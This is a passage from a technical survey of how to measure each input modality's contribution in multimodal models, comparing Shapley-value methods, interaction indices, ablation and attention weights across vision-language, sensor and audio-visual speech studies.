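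These checks do not make an unnatural input natural. Huang notes that zeroing a head puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, but did not repeat the tests with means or values from other examples instead of zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with means for this reason. In a fusion model, a second photograph that differs only in the colour of the bus is usually a better replacement than a grey rectangle, but someone has to find or make such a photograph for every example.

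An effect that survives all these controls may still be general damage rather than the loss of a particular function. Huang tested for this by comparing the effect on copying with the effect on arithmetic. The selected heads mattered 0.139 nats more for copying than for arithmetic, but random sets of heads reached that difference often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. On DistilGPT2 the difference was clear, at 0.492 nats. A claim that certain connections carry the colour of the bus needs a similar comparison. Blocking them should change the answer to "What colour is the bus?" much more than the answer to "How many people are waiting?".

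## Shapley values and interactions between modalities

Removing one of two redundant sources may not change the output, so each can have an ablation effect of zero even if the model uses both. The Shapley value handles this overlap by averaging a source's effect over the different combinations of other sources. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. In a fusion model, the players are the sources and the winnings are the output.

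### Definition and properties

The calculation needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the output when the sources in the set $S$ are intact and all the others are missing. Suppose someone removes every source and then restores them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of source $j$ is the average change in the output at the moment $j$ returns:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) \big].$$

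Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ return before $j$. No other way of dividing the output satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two sources with the same effect in every combination have equal values.
- Dummy: a source that never changes the output has a value of zero.
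- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two other outputs, a source's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Ablation effects satisfy all of these properties except efficiency, which is why the two accuracy drops that Tvacke and colleagues measured on one gesture dataset could add up to more than the model's accuracy.

In the A and B model from the previous sections, masking one source sends its attention weight to the other. The score is 1 with neither source (setting the attention output to zero), 1.5 with A, 5 with B and 2.2 with both. A adds 0.5 if it returns first and −2.8 if it returns second, while B adds 4 or 0.7. The Shapley values are therefore

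$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 2.8) = -1.15, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 0.7) = 2.35 .$$

The Shapley values sum to 1.2, the amount that attention adds to the score. Source A has 80% of the attention weight but a negative Shapley value, because its presence takes weight away from source B. Other ways of removing the sources give different Shapley values for the same model and input.

| Removal | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
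|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, softmax renormalised | 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 2.2 | −1.15 | 2.35 |
| Zero value vector, weights kept | 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Dataset mean, weights kept | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The axioms guarantee unique Shapley values only for a given value function $v$, and $v$ depends on what replaces a removed modality. A Shapley value for "the image" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies what replaced the image.

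### Redundant and complementary inputs

With two sources, the Shapley value is the average of a source's effect on its own and its ablation effect. This gives sensible credit to redundant sources, but it can obscure the important difference between sources that are each sufficient and sources that are both necessary. For example, suppose a photograph and its caption replace the two paths in the previous section's toy models. Each input then has the same Shapley value in both models, even though either input is enough for "red" in one model and both are necessary in the other.

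| Quantity | Either input is enough | Both inputs are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each input on its own | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation effect of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction index | −1 | +1 |

If the camera fails, one model still works and the other doesn't, yet their Shapley values are identical. The interaction index tells them apart. For two sources $i$ and $j$ it is

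$$I_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\}) + v(\varnothing),$$

and with more sources it averages the same difference over the sets of remaining sources. A negative index means that the sources overlap or interfere, and a positive one means that they achieve more together than separately.

In the A and B model, the index is −3.3 under masking and 0 when the weights stay fixed. All of the interaction under masking comes from the competition for attention weight. A researcher who masks tokens may therefore find a strong interaction between modalities whose contents the model only adds together.

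Measured interactions also depend on the scale of the model's output. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) studies a model that predicts the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue slides and gene activity. It computes Shapley values on the logarithm of the risk, because exponentiating would create interactions the model had not learned. If each modality adds 1 to a log-risk of 0, the interaction is zero on the log scale but $(e-1)^2$, or about 2.95, on the risk scale.

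### MM-SHAP and the use of absolute values

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, turn token-level Shapley values into one share per modality. They replace missing text tokens with a mask token and set the pixels of missing image patches to zero. After estimating a Shapley value for every token, they add up the absolute values within each modality:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|} .$$

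MM-SHAP takes the absolute values of tokens' Shapley values to measure whether each token is active, whichever way it pushes the output. If two text tokens have values of +0.5 and −0.5 and a single image token has +0.2, the text's share is 1.0/1.2, or 83%, although its net effect is zero and the image accounts for the entire change in the output. If the effects simply add up, treating the two text tokens as one player would reduce the text's share to 0%. MM-SHAP therefore measures activity in a way that depends on how the input is divided into players, and a large share does not mean that removing the whole modality would change the answer.

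Taking absolute values also counts estimation errors as contribution. A token with no effect should have a value of zero, but a noisy estimate will be slightly positive or negative, and either error increases its modality's share. Parcalabescu and Frank sample only $2p+1$ combinations for $p$ tokens. With 16 image patches and 16 text tokens, that is 65 combinations out of 4.3 billion. They limit one bias by using more and smaller patches for longer texts, which keeps the numbers of image and text tokens similar.

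Their main result is that models differ in which modality they favour. CLIP, which encodes image and text separately, was balanced, LXMERT leaned towards the image, and versions of a model called ALBEF leaned towards the text. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether vision-language models neglect the image or the text in general, and Parcalabescu and Frank attribute this partly to their use of accuracy to measure contributions. (A later section covers Dr. SHAP-AV, which applies Shapley values to audio-visual speech recognition.)

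### Separating interactions from main effects

InterSHAP, which Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treats whole modalities as players and reports their interaction as a separate share. It needs no labelled data and works with more than two modalities. *MSCR* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate a training method, defines a modality's main effect as its Shapley value minus its interactions with the others. With an image $I$ and a text $T$, each Shapley value contains half of the interaction, so the main effects are $v(\{I\}) - v(\varnothing)$ and $v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing)$. For a single example, the share is

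$$\frac{|I_{IT}|}{|v(\{I\}) - v(\varnothing)| + |v(\{T\}) - v(\varnothing)| + |I_{IT}|} .$$

The factor of one half is easy to get wrong. In a worked example in the glioma paper, the slide adds 0.4 on its own, gene activity adds 0.6 and both together add 1.05. The paper puts the interaction's share at about 2.4% because it counts only half of the interaction and uses the slide's Shapley value of 0.425 as its main effect. With main effects of 0.4 and 0.6 and the whole interaction of 0.05, the share is 4.8%, though the example is nearly additive either way.

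The share is 100% for the model that needs both inputs and 33% for the model in which either is enough. A high share can therefore come from redundancy as well as complementary information. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that a new training objective raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a dataset for detecting humour in talks, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on the medical dataset MIMIC. It presents this as strong evidence of richer complementary interactions, but greater redundancy could also have raised the share. *MSCR* adds a more direct check, measuring how often the fused model is right when predictors trained on one modality are wrong.

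*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), which replaces a missing input with an edited one. Generative models edit the image and the text until the classifier's prediction changes. CMA then measures the log-odds of the original prediction for all four combinations of original and edited inputs. For two modalities, its main effects and interaction have the same formulas as InterSHAP's, so the methods differ in what replaces a missing input rather than in how they divide the output. CMA also keeps the signs of these effects, although its percentages use absolute values.

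Hasić and colleagues tested several methods on classifiers whose task depended on only one modality. Each input paired a picture of a digit with a text record containing an independently chosen number. One classifier had to identify the digit and another the number. The table shows the average share each method gave to the correct modality, and how often it ranked that modality first, on 100 inputs per classifier.

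| Method | Image task: image share | Image ranked first | Text task: text share | Text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 83.9% | 94.3% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 63.1% | 99.7% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| MM-SHAP | 45.0% | 28.0% | 64.6% | 97.0% |
| InterSHAP | 91.2% | 100% | 91.9% | 100% |
| CMA | 87.7% | 100% | 88.5% | 100% |

MM-SHAP usually attributed more importance to the text, even when the task needed only the image. KernelSHAP, which also estimates Shapley values for small parts of the input, was biased toward the image. The methods that treat each modality as one player identified the correct modality every time, which suggests that adding up many token values caused much of the error. However, these tasks were simple and had a clear answer, which real photographs and questions rarely have.

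In a second test, the researchers taught a classifier of chest X-rays and reports to use a hospital marker in the image as a shortcut. The average image share was 19% without the marker and 78% with it. Both CMA and InterSHAP separated shortcut cases from normal ones perfectly, but there were at most 10 test inputs per group. CMA had the advantage of also locating the marker through its edits. The edited region's overlap with the true one was 0.84 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.15 for the best alternative.

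*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction index for every pair of image patch and text token. The paper reports four patterns, because both positive and negative interactions can accompany right or wrong answers. More interaction between image and text is therefore not a sign of better reasoning. For example, a model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?" when positive interactions made up 41% of the total interaction strength. When asked for the colour of a bottle top, it answered "orange" instead of "white", with positive interactions at 62%.

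Two details complicate MultiSHAP's results. Wang and Wang describe the output both as the score of the predicted answer and as the score of the true answer, which differ exactly when the model is wrong. Their pseudocode also samples uniformly from all subsets of features, so sets containing about half of the features are overrepresented, whereas the Shapley interaction index gives every set size the same total weight. They mention stratifying the samples by size, which could correct this.

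### Contribution to the prediction and to accuracy

As the previous section noted, a source that pushes the model towards a wrong answer affects the output but harms accuracy. Parcalabescu and Frank give another reason to distinguish a source's effect on the output from its effect on accuracy. If a model correctly decides that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat, it would probably also report a mismatch for a blank picture. Removing the dog would then leave accuracy unchanged, even if the model had examined the picture closely.

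Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, use the model's accuracy on a dataset as the value function and replace a missing modality with zeros. When both modalities are missing, they use the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Each modality's score is its Shapley value divided by the model's accuracy with all modalities present. A separate cooperation score equals the interaction index when there are two modalities.

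On tweets with pictures, a text-only model classified sentiment as well as the multimodal models did, and the SHAPE scores also indicated that the image added little. The models did learn to combine their inputs when judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task that requires both sentences. Hu and colleagues conclude that fusing fairly early is better for such tasks. They also criticise the perceptual score, an earlier measure based on the drop in accuracy after shuffling one modality, because it does not measure marginal contribution when there are more than two modalities. By their own formula, the two measures can differ even with two modalities if the cooperation score is not zero.

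A poor replacement for a removed modality can badly distort SHAPE's results. In the test by Hasić and colleagues, SHAPE attributed 87.8% to the interaction between image and text for the classifier that needed only the image, possibly because that classifier failed when its text was blank.

A study of brain activity shows how to measure both kinds of contribution in one model. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, adapted a multimodal model to predict brain scans of four people watching television. They replaced missing video, audio or text with its average embedding and ran all eight combinations, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted response of a brain region, $y$ the measured response and $\phi_m$ the part of the prediction that comes from modality $m$. They report

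$$\text{share of the prediction} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\phi_m, \hat{y})}{\operatorname{var}(\hat{y})}, \qquad \text{contribution to accuracy} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\phi_m, y)}{\sigma_{\hat{y}} \, \sigma_y} .$$

The shares sum to one, and the contributions sum to the correlation between prediction and measurement, apart from a small remainder for token arrangement. Suppose the video's part matches the true response perfectly and the audio's part is unrelated noise with the same variance. Each then has a 50% share of the prediction, but the video contributes 0.71 to the correlation and the audio contributes nothing.

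In the adapted model, video supplied 72.5% of the prediction for early visual cortex, and audio supplied 72.9% for auditory cortex. The inputs overlapped heavily. Video alone achieved 71% of the full correlation of about 0.326, and audio alone achieved 76%. Removing video lowered the correlation by only 0.0675, removing audio by only 0.0665, and removing the transcript by 0.0103. These drops total 0.144, less than half of the full correlation.

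Ying and colleagues also traced where each modality's information left the model. They found that 15.3% of the prediction came from information that entered through one modality and left through another modality's token positions, up from 8.9% before they adapted the model. Audio positions, for example, carried some of the video's information, so anyone measuring contribution by attention to those positions would credit audio for information that came from video.

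Shapley credit can also change a lot when a researcher adds inputs. In *MERIT*, Alavi and Williamson (2026) decode which of four talkers a person is listening to. Their decoder combines the talkers' audio with five other streams: EEG, gaze, head motion, scene motion and an image of what the listener is looking at. They shuffle a stream across test examples to remove its information, and calculate exact Shapley values from all 32 combinations of shuffled and intact streams. They never shuffle the audio, so it receives no credit. The decoder's accuracy with all five streams shuffled shows how well it can identify the talker from audio alone.

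Adding the other streams to EEG raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.7%, but EEG's credit fell from 39.7 to 22.2 percentage points. The image of what the listener was looking at received 28.7 points. Alavi and Williamson conclude that the extra streams let the model rely less on EEG. That may be true, but overlap between the streams could by itself produce the same fall. In the model where either input is enough, adding the second halves the credit of the first even if the model uses the first exactly as before. One could separate the two explanations by shuffling every stream except EEG in the fused model and comparing its accuracy with that of the EEG-only model.

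### Attention weights as Shapley values

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) claims to prove that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. Its first proposition is that if one player receives more attention than another, the weights are not the Shapley values of any game, where a game is a set of players and a value function.

Taken literally, this is false. For any list of numbers $a_j$, one can define the additive game

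$$v(S) = \sum_{j \in S} a_j .$$

Source $j$ adds $a_j$ to the value of every combination it joins, so its Shapley value is $a_j$. For attention weights of 0.8 on A and 0.2 on B, the game's value is 0.8 for A alone, 0.2 for B alone and 1 for both.

The proof rules this out by fixing the payoff as the sum of the attention weights, on the grounds that efficiency requires it. Efficiency does fix the total for the full set of players, but not the value of any smaller set. For smaller sets, the proof assumes that the remaining weights grow to sum to one whenever a player is missing. Each token then adds 1 to the total if it attends to others and 0 if it doesn't, however much attention it receives, so these values cannot match unequal weights.

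The result therefore concerns the total attention in a network that renormalises its weights, which is not what people want to explain. It is more useful to ask whether the weights match the Shapley values of the model's output, and sometimes they do. If A and B added the same amount $c$ per unit of weight, zeroing their value vectors would give Shapley values of $0.8c$ and $0.2c$, in proportion to the weights. Masking would give $c/2$ to each regardless of the weights, because either source alone would receive all the weight and produce the same score as both.

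Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's positive result concerns attention flow, which traces attention weights through the layers as if they were pipe capacities. They prove that the flows through tokens in one layer are Shapley values when the payoff is the total flow. But they calculate the flow once for the whole network and define each set's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. This makes the game additive, and any numbers, including raw attention weights, are Shapley values if they are calculated once and added up this way.

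The axioms are therefore little evidence of whether attention flow is faithful. For example, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token has no flow in one layer but did in the layer before, the model must already have extracted all its information about the label. The dummy axiom shows only that the token adds nothing to the total flow. They acknowledge that the result holds only for this payoff, which does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. They describe the payoff as reflecting the model's confidence, but the calculation uses neither the value vectors nor the output.

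They also state that leave-one-out values can be Shapley values only in a degenerate case. They correctly note that the two differ when sources are redundant. But the two are equal in any additive game, as with A and B when the weights stay fixed.

### Conditional and interventional removal

The choice of a replacement raises a more basic question when the inputs are correlated. A conditional value function replaces the missing inputs with values that fit the ones still present. An interventional one draws them without regard to what is present:

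$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big],$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the set of missing inputs. Suppose half of all buses are red, captions always agree with photographs, and a model reads only the caption. For a red bus, interventional removal gives the caption a Shapley value of 0.5 and the photograph 0. Conditional removal gives each 0.25, because a photograph of a red bus implies a caption that mentions one.

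Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for interventional removal. They observe that SHAP, a popular software package, was justified in terms of conditional expectations but approximated them with unconditional ones, and they consider the unconditional ones conceptually right. Their argument seems correct when the question is which input a model used, since a photograph the model never reads cannot have caused its output.

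*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses interventions, but argues that interventional Shapley values ignore how the inputs affect each other in the world. If a photographer writes the caption after taking the picture, changing the bus would change the caption too. Causal Shapley values include such effects, so they measure the influence of the bus itself, whereas interventional values measure only that of the model's inputs. Calculating them requires knowledge of what causes what.

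In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and colleagues (2020) criticise both kinds of removal. Conditional values can credit an input that the model ignores, although this may help an auditor looking for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. They also require a model of how all the inputs are related. Interventional values depend on how the model behaves with impossible inputs, such as a photograph of a red bus with a caption about a blue one. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on such artificial inputs, so that the models' explanations looked fair.

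Treating whole modalities as players reduces this problem because the patches of a replacement photograph still fit together, but the photograph may still clash with the caption. CMA has the same difficulty because it combines original images with edited texts. The choice of replacement may sometimes matter little. When Ying and colleagues replaced missing inputs with those from another episode instead of an average, the leading modality stayed the same for 98.2% of brain regions.

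### Objections to the averaging

Shapley values also depend on the number of players. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of an input changes the credit given to the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose either the photograph or the caption is enough for "red", so each has a value of ½. Adding a copy of the caption as a third player reduces the photograph's value to ⅓. If "red" instead requires both the photograph and the caption, and either copy of the caption will do, the photograph's value rises from ½ to ⅔.

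One reply is to average only over orders in which causes precede their effects. A copy then gets no credit, and the other values stay the same. Kumar and colleagues object that the resulting values depend on how much the researcher knows about the causes.

They also argue that the additivity axiom suits additive models but may mislead for others. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, all inputs get equal credit, regardless of their size. For example, inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each gets ½. The equal split is easier to accept because replacing either input with its average reduces the output to zero. Reporting the interaction index makes this clear, since both main effects are zero and the interaction is 1.

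A positive Shapley value also doesn't show which way to change an input. In another of their examples, the output is $2 - (x-1)^2$ and $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$ the output is 2, compared with an average of 0, so the input's Shapley value is +2. But raising $x$ further would lower the output.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a stronger criticism, showing that exact Shapley values can credit irrelevant inputs and give relevant ones zero. An input is relevant here if it belongs to some smallest possible set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

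Suppose a model outputs 1 if the photograph or the caption indicates red, and each does so independently half of the time. When the photograph indicates red and the caption doesn't, the photograph alone guarantees the output, so the caption is irrelevant. The caption's Shapley value is still −⅛, because the caption makes an output of 1 less likely when the photograph is unknown. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that the approach is fundamentally flawed and suggests that some sets of inputs should not count as coalitions. But the value of −⅛ is correct as a measure of the caption's average effect, which is different from whether the caption is needed to guarantee the output. A nonzero Shapley value therefore doesn't prove that an input was needed.

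### The cost of computation

An exact calculation for $n$ inputs needs $2^n$ runs of the model per example. That is 4 runs for two modalities and 32 for MERIT's five streams, but about $10^{188}$ for 576 image tokens and 50 text tokens. Researchers therefore have to estimate token values by sampling orders or combinations of tokens, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that the error bounds can be loose.

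Sampling is still slow. On a laptop, MultiSHAP took 17.5 seconds per example with 32 samples and 70 seconds with 128. CMA needs only four combinations per set of edits, but generating the edits took 45 to 71 seconds per example on one graphics processor. Attention weights are available after a single run. But for a model with two or three modalities, exact Shapley values from simple replacements take only four or eight runs, so computing time is a weak reason to use attention mass instead.

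## Evidence from sensor, audio-visual and time-series models

Few published studies of sensor, speech or medical models seem to report both attention weights and the effects of removing each input from the same trained network, although measuring removal effects for four inputs takes only four extra runs per example. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, compared the two in a small wearable-sensor model and found almost no relation between them.

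### Attention and removal effects in BioSync

BioSync scores a person's risk of cognitive decline from 22 summary features in four groups: heart-rate variability, EEG, wrist movement and speech. Each group becomes one token, a vector of length 8. A learned fusion token attends to the four modality tokens in a single layer with two heads, and its final vector $z$ feeds the score. A parallel linear branch takes all the features $\bar{x}$ directly:

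$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(w_{\text{deep}} \cdot z + w_{\text{wide}} \cdot \bar{x} + b\big).$$

The linear branch is a bypass, and on its own it would be a logistic regression, the standard linear model for sorting people into two classes. The whole network has 1,119 parameters.

A modality's attention weight here is the weight the fusion token places on it, averaged over the two heads and rescaled so that the four weights sum to one. The researchers measured the removal effect by ablation with mean replacement, setting a modality's features to their training average and recording the drop in AUC. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is chance.

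The people were simulated. In seven scenarios, the modalities mostly provide separate evidence of one or more hidden causes. In an eighth, the class is the sign of a hidden heart value multiplied by a hidden EEG value, so neither is informative without the other. Movement and speech each carry a weak signal in that scenario. The table lists the modalities in the order heart, EEG, movement, speech.

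| Scenario | Removal effects (AUC) | Attention weights | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cause | 0.024, 0.018, 0.018, 0.008 | 0.250 for all four | 0.00 |
| Signs in only some modalities | 0.041, 0.023, 0.039, 0.023 | 0.249, 0.250, 0.250, 0.251 | −0.32 |
| Speech uninformative | 0.037, 0.026, 0.027, −0.002 | 0.250 for all four | 0.17 |
| Nonlinear relations | 0.025, 0.017, 0.029, 0.008 | 0.251, 0.250, 0.249, 0.250 | 0.32 |
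| Interaction, 360 people | 0.074, 0.071, 0.069, 0.024 | 0.254, 0.252, 0.248, 0.246 | 0.40 |
| Interaction, 1,440 people | 0.069, 0.068, 0.045, 0.028 | 0.255, 0.254, 0.245, 0.246 | 0.70 |

Across the first seven scenarios, the mean attention weights stayed between 0.249 and 0.251, while the removal effects ranged from −0.002 to +0.041. The rank correlation between them ran from −0.32 to +0.32, with a mean of 0.07. The mismatch was clearest in the scenario with uninformative speech, where speech received a quarter of the attention even though removing it made the model very slightly better.

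### Why the weights stayed near uniform

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that the keys are linear functions of features that average zero. Noise in a sensor therefore scatters its key in all directions without shifting it in any one direction, and the sensor's average weight hardly changes. The same noise makes the value vector longer, so a noisy sensor can keep its usual weight and pass on a larger vector.

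Another explanation is how the model was trained. The standard version used plain gradient descent for 500 passes through the data, and each weight's standard deviation across people was only about 0.018. The researchers tried other settings on the scenario with one shared cause.

| Training | Variation of weights between people | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.018 | 0.874 |
| Four times as long | 0.043 | 0.832 |
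| Adam, an optimiser with adaptive steps | 0.089 | 0.769 |
| Standard, with a sharper softmax | 0.075 | 0.872 |

They conclude that the near-uniform weights result largely from optimisation at this model and sample size, and that forcing the weights to vary doesn't make them more useful. In the last row, however, sharpening the softmax made the weights four times as variable with almost no loss of accuracy, so the losses in the middle rows probably come from overfitting rather than from uneven attention. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the more variable weights would have tracked the removal effects better.

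The third explanation, the linear branch, seems the most important. In the scenario with one shared cause, the linear branch alone had an AUC of 0.874, the attention branch alone 0.719, and the full model 0.870. A separate logistic regression, which has no attention, had removal effects of 0.026, 0.019, 0.019 and 0.006, nearly the same as BioSync's. Most of the removal effects in that scenario must therefore have come through the linear branch, which bypasses attention, so the attention weights could not reflect them.

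The interaction scenario supports this reading. A linear model cannot use the product of two hidden values, so only the attention branch could draw on heart and EEG data. Removing either one from the logistic regression changed its AUC by at most 0.004, but removing either from BioSync lowered its AUC by about 0.07. Attention also gave more weight to the heart and EEG tokens in this scenario, and its correlation with the removal effects was higher than in any other. The weights may carry some information about contribution when the attention branch does something the rest of the model cannot.

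The results therefore show that BioSync's attention weights don't explain its output. They are weaker evidence about attention in general, because most of the scenarios gave the model little reason to use attention. The researchers also trained a version without the linear bypass branch. Comparing that version's weights with its own removal effects would show how much of the mismatch comes from the branch.

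### Ranking four modalities

A rank correlation over four items is a blunt instrument. If $d_m$ is the difference between modality $m$'s rank by attention and its rank by removal effect, Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ modalities is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Four modalities have only 24 possible orderings. If attention were unrelated to contribution, rankings of the modalities by each would agree perfectly once in 24 times, and Spearman's $\rho$ would reach 0.8 or more once in six. Perfect agreement and perfect reversal together have a probability of 8.3%, so a single comparison of rankings of four modalities cannot reach significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

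Zhou and colleagues noted that EEG ranked first in both attention and single-modality accuracy in their emotion model. With three modalities, two rankings would share a first place by chance one time in three and agree completely one time in six.

BioSync's correlations are more informative than this because each is an average over eight simulated datasets. By chance, a single correlation over four items has a standard deviation of 0.58, and an average of eight has a standard deviation of 0.20 if the datasets are independent, so values of −0.32 and +0.32 are unremarkable. The overall mean of 0.07 is taken over 56 rankings, for which the chance standard deviation is about 0.08. The data are therefore consistent with either no correlation or a weak one of up to about 0.2. The 0.70 in the larger interaction scenario is more than three standard deviations above zero, so it is unlikely to be due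 to chance.

Near-ties add to the instability. With 360 people and a standard deviation of 0.018, the sampling error of a mean weight is about 0.001, which is as large as most of the differences between the weights being ranked. In the smaller interaction scenario, the mean weights and mean removal effects in the table rank all four modalities in the same order ($\rho = 1$), but the average correlation within the individual datasets was only 0.40, so reporting only the averages would overstate the agreement.

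Even a correct ranking of the modalities doesn't show how much more one contributes than another. In the larger interaction scenario, heart data received 4% more attention than speech, but removing heart data lowered AUC 2.5 times as much. Another test would be to check, across people, whether removing a modality has a larger effect when its weight is higher. This would give 360 pairs for each modality instead of four points in total. It would have to use the change in each person's score, because AUC can only be calculated for a group.

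### Sensor quality and the learned gate

The simulations also fix each sensor's true signal-to-noise ratio. The effect of removing a sensor correlated only loosely with this ratio, with rank correlations from −0.10 to +0.85 and a mean of +0.37. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues call the removal effect the more informative measure but an imprecise one at this sample size. Redundancy probably also weakens the correlation, because the other sensors can compensate when a very good one is removed. Agreement was best in the scenario with uninformative speech, where one modality was clearly the least informative.

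The designers had hoped that attention would act like precision weighting, the statistical rule for combining independent noisy estimates of one quantity. It gives estimate $m$, with noise variance $\sigma_m^2$, the weight

$$\frac{\sigma_m^{-2}}{\sum_j \sigma_j^{-2}} .$$

If one of four estimates has three times the noise of the others, it should get 3.6% of the weight and the others 32.1% each. Attention weights did not follow this pattern. In one experiment, bursts of interference hit the heart and EEG sensors together. The correlation between the extent of the interference and the attention weight was between −0.08 and +0.02 for the heart sensor and between +0.03 and +0.06 for EEG. A sensible weighting rule would have made both correlations clearly negative.

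A later variant multiplies each modality's score in the linear branch by a learned gate,

$$g_m = 2\,\sigma(\gamma_m + \delta_m \tilde{q}_m),$$

where $\tilde{q}_m$ is a rescaled indicator of signal quality and $\gamma_m$ and $\delta_m$ are learned. The gate starts at 1 and can move between 0 and 2. In a scenario where sensors failed at random for different people, the gate's correlation with true reliability was 0.78, compared with 0.24 for attention.

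This comparison favors the gate, which receives the quality indicator as an input. The indicator itself had a correlation of 0.82 with reliability, so the gate learned to pass on information it had been given, while attention had to infer reliability from the features. The gate raised the model's AUC from 0.783 to 0.828, but a gated logistic regression without attention reached 0.845.

The gate also failed when unreliable sensors were combined with the interaction between heart and EEG data. Its correlation with reliability fell to between 0.11 and 0.15, slightly below attention's. The gate learns only through the linear branch, where heart and EEG data have no separate effect to learn from. Even a gate that tracked reliability perfectly would not measure contribution, since a microphone can work flawlessly and still record nothing relevant to the diagnosis.

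### Simulated people and real recordings

The comparison of attention with removal effects comes entirely from simulated data. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues checked a related simulation of diabetes against smartwatch recordings from 70 people, and all five features separated the groups less well in the recordings. The average absolute correlation between features was 0.35 in the recordings and 0.14 in the simulation. More correlated features contain more overlapping information, so removing one sensor from a model of real people might have even less effect than in the simulations.

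On real recordings from WESAD, a dataset of 15 people under stress, removing the pulse token lowered the submitted model's AUC from 0.976 to 0.906, while removing the motion token raised it to 0.983. The published comparison of removal effects with attention weights does not cover these recordings. A network with one attention layer and 1,119 parameters is also much smaller than a transformer with dozens of layers, where attention probably mixes more context and does more of the computation.

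### Audio and video in speech recognition

Audio-visual speech recognition allows a larger test of how models respond to a failing input, because researchers can add noise to the audio without changing the video. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) measured how much audio and video each contributed in six models that transcribe speech from both. They estimated the Shapley value of every audio and video feature for the log-probability of each generated word piece, replacing omitted features with zeros. They then added up the absolute values to get each modality's share, as MM-SHAP does for images and text.

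On LRS3, a collection of TED talks, audio's share was 63% to 73% in most models when the sound was clean. It fell to between 39% and 46% with babble at a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 decibels (ten times as much noise power as speech power). The table gives audio's share on LRS2, a collection of BBC programmes.

| Model | Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4% | 62.2% | 52.7% | 46.0% |
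| Omni-AVSR | 59.9% | 57.3% | 48.8% | 42.7% |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 90.2% | 88.3% |

Most of the shift in the first two models happened below 0 dB, where the noise is louder than the speech. Auto-AVSR barely shifted. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute this to its fusion layer, which applies fixed learned weights regardless of sound quality. That can only be part of the reason, because a layer with fixed weights still passes on different amounts of each signal when its inputs change.

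They also conclude that these patterns come from each model's architecture, not from the dataset. Whisper-Flamingo is an exception. At −10 dB, audio's share was 88% on LRS2 but only about 40% on LRS3. The researchers suspect that its video encoder, adapted to LRS3, performed poorly on LRS2. If so, a modality's share can change by nearly 50 points without any change in architecture.

*Dr. SHAP-AV* does not compare these shares with attention weights. It does conjecture that audio keeps a large share in heavy noise because the decoder, which writes the text, continues to attend to audio regardless of its quality. This is plausible, but contributions alone cannot establish it, because audio could keep its share through long value vectors or a bypass even if its attention weights had dropped.

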